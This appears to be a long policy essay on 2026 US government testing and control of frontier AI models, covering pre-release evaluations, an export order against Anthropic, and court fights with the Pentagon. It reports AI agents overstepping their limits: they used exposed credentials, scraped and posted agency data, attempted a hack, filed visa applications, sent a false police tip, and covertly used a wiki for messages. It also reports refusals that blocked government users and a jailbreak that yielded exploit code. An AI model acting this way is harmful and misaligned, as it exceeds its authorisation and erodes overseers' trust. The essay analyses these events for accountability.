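Supporters of close cooperation think officials should see new models early so they know what is coming. But officials who see a model before its release can also try to delay the release or choose who gets the model first. In 2026 the US government tested unreleased models, asked OpenAI to delay a launch, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and reportedly began approving the first customers for new models. It is much easier to see how officials gained control that year than to find a decision that early access improved.

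### From research agreements to a say over releases

The testing agreements began as research. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The office had no power to stop a launch. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

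On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, which houses CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that officials weren't blocking releases at that point, but that their reviews could affect how and when new models reached the public.

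Four weeks later, Trump signed his order on advanced AI. It imposes duties only on agencies, and developers' participation is voluntary. A company can choose not to ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", withhold the model from the government until launch, and pick its own early customers.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the government's 30 days of access come before "other trusted partners" get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September.

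The order's promise not to require a licence covers only its section on frontier models. A later section preserves every power that the law already gives a department, so the Commerce Department kept its export powers.

### What a test involves

Testers can learn little about a model's abilities from a refusal. A model that refuses to write a computer virus might be unable to write one, or it might be able to but trained to refuse. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers can measure the model's abilities on such a version, then try to get around the safeguards on the version that customers will use.

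Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. The TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group, regularly gives feedback. One stated aim is "voluntary product improvements", so developers presumably hear at least some of the results. NIST's announcement sets no length for a test and mentions no power to delay a release.

Before Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours over several weeks trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

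Even a long test can miss a weakness that the public finds within days. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer, and all fail. They can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate they would see 3,000 straight failures only about 5 percent of the time. But the true rate might be 1 in 2,000. If users made 500,000 attempts in the first week, about 250 would then succeed. Attackers also copy whatever works, so a single success can matter more than the average success rate.

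By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. NIST's announcement doesn't name those models or give any findings.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The result suited an administration that wanted to promote American AI, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and check the result. CAISI's predecessor also published joint reports with the British institute on two American models in late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Outsiders can therefore judge CAISI's methods reasonably well, but they can't tell what CAISI told other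 officials about an unreleased American model, or whether anyone acted on that information.

NIST's announcement doesn't give CAISI's staff numbers or budget. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and is also part of the Commerce Department, wants to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). The bureau polices chips, machine tools and much else, so the budgets aren't directly comparable. Still, the department seems to have far more money for restricting technology than for finding out what AI models can do.

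### Why Fable 5 went offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

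The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so a French engineer in San Francisco would need a licence just as one in Paris would. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out all its users, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

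The suspension therefore followed from the export controls. They lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, since every customer felt the effect of the order. But according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the department had threatened criminal charges, and a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a complete shutdown for that reason alone.

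Lutnick's official reason for the restrictions was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) notes that he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

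Two officials gave a fuller account anonymously in The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. They said that several weeks before the order, Anthropic sent the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, and officials approved it. Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more had already received access, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls, while others in the administration urged caution. Then Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable, and officials asked Trump to approve the controls.

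A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this, saying the company had quickly cut off the Korean firm, had not withheld the firm's name, and had heard no threat of export controls until the day they were imposed. The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded to Amazon's report. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first dismissed the problem and refused to do anything, while a source close to the company denied any refusal (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

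The officials' best argument is the extra 50 organisations. If their account is right, the list they had approved grew by nearly half without their knowledge. But testing a model can't show who has received it, so earlier access wouldn't have helped. The complaint was also about Mythos, so it doesn't explain why Fable had to go offline too.

The case against Fable depended on the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but most of the models are public, so CAISI could easily repeat the tests.

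Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order at a House hearing in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was the part of the department that did such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

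If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the ban was partly meant to fix. CAISI may have had other concerns, such as what a thief could do with Mythos. Without a dated assessment from CAISI, it is hard to know whether its work led to the order or came afterwards.

### The argument over the export order

Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The Post's account suggests that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies gave their views anyway, but in private and without the formal record that a review would have left.

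Some critics doubt that the two provisions cited in the letter fit the order. One deals with military-intelligence users from specified countries, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called it an odd basis for an order that covered foreigners from every country. The other covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In a letter of 18 June, Representative Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that goes with that provision, and requested the technical evaluation behind the order.

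Reddie makes a more basic objection, that export controls are meant for things that cross a border, such as a machine, a blueprint or a file. When someone in Seoul uses Claude, the model weights stay on servers in the United States and only the answers leave the country. Models that anyone can download have so far not faced such restrictions, even though no one can control a copy once it is abroad. The department can therefore most easily stop models that stay on US servers, and these are already the easiest to monitor.

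Anthropic wanted any power to block releases to come from a law with a fair and transparent process. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release anything. That is probably true, because nobody yet knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak.

The need for speed justifies a short emergency order better than it justifies 18 days with little public explanation. An export letter takes hours and a new regulation can take months, so officials would have been right to act first and explain later if a hostile intelligence service really had been about to exploit a flaw in Fable. But Fable stayed offline for 12 days after Axios (2026) published an interview on 19 June in which Trump said he might have seen Anthropic as a national security threat a week earlier, but no longer did.

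In response to the order, Anthropic built a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. If weaker models can do the same things, the gain in security was small.

The concessions to the government may matter more. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It also promised to supply computing power for government tests and staff to work alongside the testers. Some of this continued earlier work, but Anthropic made the promises public on the day the controls ended. In this case the government used control to get more access. The extra staff and computing power should help CAISI, which is a small office, but they also make it depend more on a company it is supposed to examine.

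### Who gets a new model first

In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. He also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Three weeks later CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Now the government had to approve the members of both, under a programme called Gold Eagle. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

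Other evidence makes the report believable, even though it rests on two anonymous sources. Officials had approved the Mythos list weeks before the export order, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at officials' request. The June order invites companies to choose partners together with the government. Companies can still refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. When a member of Congress asked at the July hearing whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the order's voluntary path.

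There is a reasonable case for letting officials vet the list. An AI company may not know that a foreign telecommunications firm has ties to Chinese intelligence, and one bad choice could give a powerful hacking tool to people who would misuse it. But early access also has commercial value, since a bank that gets Mythos a month before its rivals can fix its software a month sooner. If officials choose the bank, its rivals will want to know why, and the June order gives them no way to find out or appeal.

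*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union's approach. The EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under powers published in the EU's AI Act, whereas the June order relies on a threshold that nobody outside can see. RUSI also warns that when each company negotiates alone, the government can press hardest on the one that is already in trouble. A common standard would give the companies a firmer basis for refusing. However, RUSI admits that even under a published law, AI companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

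Secrecy about the list also makes it harder to answer Ball's fear that the government will end up monopolising frontier AI. If officials published the criteria and the number of organisations they rejected, outsiders could at least see whether the programme was widening or narrowing access.

### When officials learned about the agents

In 2026, companies' AI agents interfered with the government's websites several times. If close ties produce timely knowledge, officials should have been among the first to hear about these incidents.

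One OpenAI agent found login details exposed online and used them to get public data from the Census Bureau. Other OpenAI agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it on an online forum. An agent that seems to have come from OpenAI made a crude, failed attempt to hack the Education Department's civil rights website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) attributes the report of that attempt to Transluce, an independent research lab. All three agencies said they knew of no harm to their systems or private data.

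A model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the agency knew | When the public heard |
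|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Census Bureau and SEC | Summer 2026 | OpenAI, during a review after the Hugging Face attack | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September |
| Suspected OpenAI agent, Education Department | Summer 2026 | Transluce, by 25 September | By 25 September | 25 September |
| Anthropic test model, State Department | May and August 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October | 9 October |

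Most of the delay in Anthropic's case came before the company knew about the visa applications. More than four months passed between the first application and its discovery, but probably no more than two or three weeks between the discovery and the report to the State Department. On 15 September Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, discussed AI safety with Lutnick and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. The State Department already had all 20 applications by then, but by the government's account Anthropic hadn't found them yet, so Brown couldn't have warned anyone.

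Anthropic signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It may already have known about the applications, but the government's statement gives the date only as "late September". If it did, it waited more than a week to tell the department concerned, which would be hard to excuse. Late on 9 October Anthropic published its own report, which confirmed several incidents, including a false murder tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. The report gave no details about the other government agencies involved. By then the Super Intelligence Force had declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional".

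The 19 applications in August came after Anthropic promised in June to tell the government about malicious activity involving its models. A company can only report what it notices, so a promise like this is of little use unless the company monitors its own tests well.

OpenAI's record on the Hugging Face attack is worse. The attack took place in July, and OpenAI first said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun investigating when OpenAI got in touch, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). A week later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into accounts on other platforms. In September, it became public that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks, according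 to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

Representative Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI's reply to its questions didn't name any government agency the company had told about the incident. OpenAI may still have told one in confidence. Altman admitted that the company hadn't disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and said it was dealing with the most serious first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

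Since 2024, OpenAI had had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau. The agreement gives CAISI access to models, but at least some of these incidents happened inside the company, during training and internal tests. A tester who receives a nearly finished model learns what it can do, but may learn nothing about what an earlier version did one weekend in May. The June order has the same gap, because its section on frontier models includes no request for incident reports.

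Transluce had no special access. It worked partly from data on the open web, and brought some of what it found to OpenAI's attention. This supports the view that public scrutiny can do more than private briefings. But Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that Transluce also found suspicious activity on sites connected to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and couldn't establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The companies' internal logs might show whose agents they were, so an inspector with a right to read those logs would probably have learned more than either CAISI or Transluce.

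### Records that would show whether access helped

Early access improves a decision only if officials would have made a worse one without it. It is easy to claim afterwards that a test was useful, so officials should write down what they plan to do before they see the result. If the record shows that they expected to raise no objection to a model, but testers then found a way to disable hospital equipment and the developer fixed this before launch, access clearly helped. If officials already planned to restrict the model and the test changed nothing, access gave them at most a better explanation for their decision.

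Three documents would answer most of the open questions about Fable 5. The government's pre-launch report would show whether its testers had already found Amazon's jailbreak and judged it minor. CAISI's risk assessment, with its date, would show whether the evaluation that Kessler described came before the letter of 12 June. Amazon's report would let independent experts check Anthropic's claim that much weaker models could do the same. Officials could publish all three with the details of the attacks blacked out.

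Incident reports need four dates: when the model acted, when the company noticed, when it told the agency, and when the agency did something about it. A long gap between the first two means the company needs better monitoring. A long gap between the second and third means the company is holding back bad news, which a legal deadline could fix.

CAISI has said that it completed more than 40 evaluations. It would be useful to know how many of them led a developer to change a model, its safeguards or its release date, and CAISI could publish that number without revealing any secrets.

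## Can a company refuse the government? The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

When Anthropic promised the government more access to its models in June 2026, it had been fighting the Pentagon in court for three months. In February it had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. Within a week, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk under two laws. A judge in California has struck down one designation, but an appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

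### From partner to security risk

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

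Anthropic's terms for military users always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They were looser than its ordinary terms in other ways, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Until the dispute, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern that the company was a supply chain risk.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged polite emails and draft clauses.

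Meanwhile, an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Officials began to doubt that they could rely on Claude. Amodei told them that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

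On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, sent the company stop-work orders.

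Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### What each side said it wanted

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though a better model might be. On mass surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also worried about gaps in the law, which would only matter more with a better model.

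He accepted that the military makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that his exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His department's best evidence was Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Needing a supplier's permission would amount to a veto if a missile were 90 seconds away, as in Michael's example. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in operational decisions beyond the two limits.

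The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute still mattered to both sides because each was thinking about later cases. An official's stated intention wouldn't bind the next defense secretary. And if the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's exceptions, other suppliers could ask for their own.

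### The terms its rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. His January order on "any lawful use" terms also covered those suppliers, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand.

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. However, OpenAI accepted the lawful-purposes standard, and its limit on autonomous weapons depended on existing law and Pentagon policy. If the Pentagon relaxed its rules on autonomous weapons, OpenAI's limit would relax too, while Anthropic's would not change.

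OpenAI also relied on a technical "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published in March, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer. Google and xAI, which both supply GenAI.mil, did not publicly insist on exceptions like Anthropic's.

Some employees at rival companies disagreed with their employers' approach. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

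### Why the dispute went to two courts

Hegseth used two overlapping laws. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) also lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier but defines the risk differently.

A company challenging a FASCSA designation goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed a petition there on 9 March (Anthropic, 2026). Section 3252 has no such route, so the company sued the same day in an ordinary federal court in San Francisco, where it could also challenge Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

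On 26 March Lin suspended all the measures before her, but these did not include the FASCSA designation, which the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend on 8 April. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. So Anthropic's early victory in California never lifted the whole ban, and the Pentagon went on removing Claude. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

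### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win if it proved that it would have done the same even without the speech.

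Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post. Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits had been in place for about two years without causing alarm, but the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

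Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change it, the company has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government later dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. It also conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

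Lin thought officials' other actions didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael had kept negotiating after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat". By April the NSA and NASA were reportedly deploying Mythos.

These facts make the sabotage claim hard to believe. They are also consistent with officials wanting to force Anthropic to sign, rather than to punish speech. Hegseth's ultimatum looked like a bargaining tactic. But the government undermined this explanation in court by saying that it worried about hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said, a danger that signing by 5 p.m. would not have removed.

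Lin ruled for Anthropic on several other grounds:

- The government gave the company no notice or chance to respond before branding it a security risk, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- Section 3252 is about the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or maliciously tamper with it, and openly insisting on contract terms is neither.
- The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it.
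- Nothing in the record discussed milder measures, although the law allows a designation only if these aren't reasonably available.

The government also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no power to give his order. It relied partly on *Youngstown*, the steel mills case, but Lin said it had made only passing references to the laws it accused Trump of exceeding.

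Her ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Officials may end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit backs the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The case depended largely on whether Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude in a way that affected how it worked.

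Anthropic argued that Congress used "manipulate" to mean hostile acts such as planting malicious code. Katsas read the word more broadly, to cover any deliberate control over how a product functions. In his view, Anthropic was certain to manipulate Claude because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but an Associated Press report on myMotherLode quoted him as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

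His practical concern was Claude's reliability. Its restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Military Times quoted him warning that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail. He thought the president and the defense secretary, rather than judges, should decide how to balance such risks.

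This is a better argument than the one in Michael's original memo. Claude can refuse a request because of how Anthropic trained it, without anyone at the company doing anything. Suppose an officer asks Claude to compare two possible routes for incoming missiles, and Claude refuses because the request mentions an attack. The officer loses the same amount of time whether or not Anthropic can access the system.

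But the disputed limits on surveillance and weapons were contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon can also look for refusals by testing a model on the tasks it plans to use it for. Such tests will miss some rare failures, whichever company made the model.

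Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as saying at the hearing in May, "This is a fundamental black box." That description could also fit ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, so reliability alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The majority could reply that Anthropic had openly said it would keep limits the Pentagon found unacceptable, and that a buyer needn't wait for a failure before acting.

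The broad reading of "manipulate" is harder to defend. Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes, so under this reading their makers also manipulate how the copiers work. Presumably no defense secretary would call a copier a national security risk, but then the secretary's judgement, much more than the definition, determines what counts as one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

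Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She disagreed with the majority on, among other things, whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she said that she had found no evidence of maliciousness and that the Pentagon hadn't supported its finding, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. All three judges were appointed by Republican presidents, Katsas and Rao by Trump and Henderson by George H. W. Bush.

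### Do the rulings conflict?

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she was applying a different law. The two laws' definitions do differ, but the two courts also disagreed about what the Pentagon did and why.

| Issue | Judge Lin, Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
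| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, and the errors mattered | Yes, and any shortfall was harmless |
| What may the Pentagon do? | Stop buying Claude by lawful means | Remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

Both courts could be right about the motive if officials had mixed reasons. Hegseth might have excluded Claude from military systems anyway, but may have wanted to punish Anthropic when he tried to cut it off from every contractor. This doesn't fully reconcile the rulings, because Lin also found retaliation in a designation that Hegseth made on the same day as the one at issue in the Washington case.

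The disagreement about process is even sharper. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court found that the Pentagon should have given Hesai a proper chance to respond, and refused to presume that this would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case thought that an earlier chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision. A real emergency could justify treating the companies differently. The Pentagon said its action against Anthropic was urgent, but it also wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months.

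In practice, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the Pentagon can't stop a contractor from using Claude elsewhere. Trump's ban on other agencies using Claude remains blocked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also challenged the court's conclusions on notice, due process and retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing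 Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This is hard to accept, because the ruling could affect any supplier that builds limits into its software. The request for a rehearing was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to hear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. An appeal to the Supreme Court would normally follow that decision.

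### What did the government threaten to take away?

The Pentagon's contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is about 0.7 percent of that revenue.

The designations and the ban on contractors threatened much more revenue than the loss of the contract did. An Anthropic executive estimated that, if every measure stood, the company would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this estimate for its own lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. But even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value of $100 million, so a 5 percent chance of that loss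 would have the same expected cost as the certain loss of a year's contract revenue.

The government's lawyers described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. They said the Section 3252 designation would let contractors use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system under an ordinary licence. The law firm Wiley lists these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth's post contained no such exceptions, and he never withdrew it.

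In response to the post, more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with questions and worries, and one partner switched to a rival's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. A contractor has good reason to be this cautious. If it makes $100 million a year from Pentagon work and saves $500,000 a year by using Claude instead of a competing model, it should switch if it sees more than a 0.5 percent chance that keeping Claude would cost it a year of that work. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban without formal action, by quietly not hiring contractors that ignored it.

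Anthropic has since said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had still passed $65 billion by the end of July, more than four times the February figure. The company may have lost sales despite this growth. The growth also doesn't show how harmful the full set of measures would have been, because Lin suspended the broadest ones after four weeks.

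### Could another company do the same?

Anthropic could refuse because it earned most of its money from other customers, could afford a long lawsuit, and had a model, Mythos, that the government still wanted. Amodei was discussing Mythos with White House officials in April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems.

A similar dispute could put a smaller company out of business. Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its defence revenue. Suppose a start-up has $50 million in yearly revenue, $30 million of it from defence contractors. Losing the same share of its defence revenue would cut its total revenue by 30 to 60 percent. Even if it won an injunction within a month, as Anthropic did, it might already have lost the customers it needed to stay in business.

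Its managers would probably sign, and they might do so without telling anyone, leaving no lawsuit or public record. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Nobody knows how many companies have changed their terms to avoid it, so one well-documented refusal can't show how often such pressure succeeds.

Refusing also achieved less than Anthropic might have hoped. The company kept its two limits, but they applied only to Claude. The law on surveillance stayed the same, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

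## Does political pressure change what AI models say?

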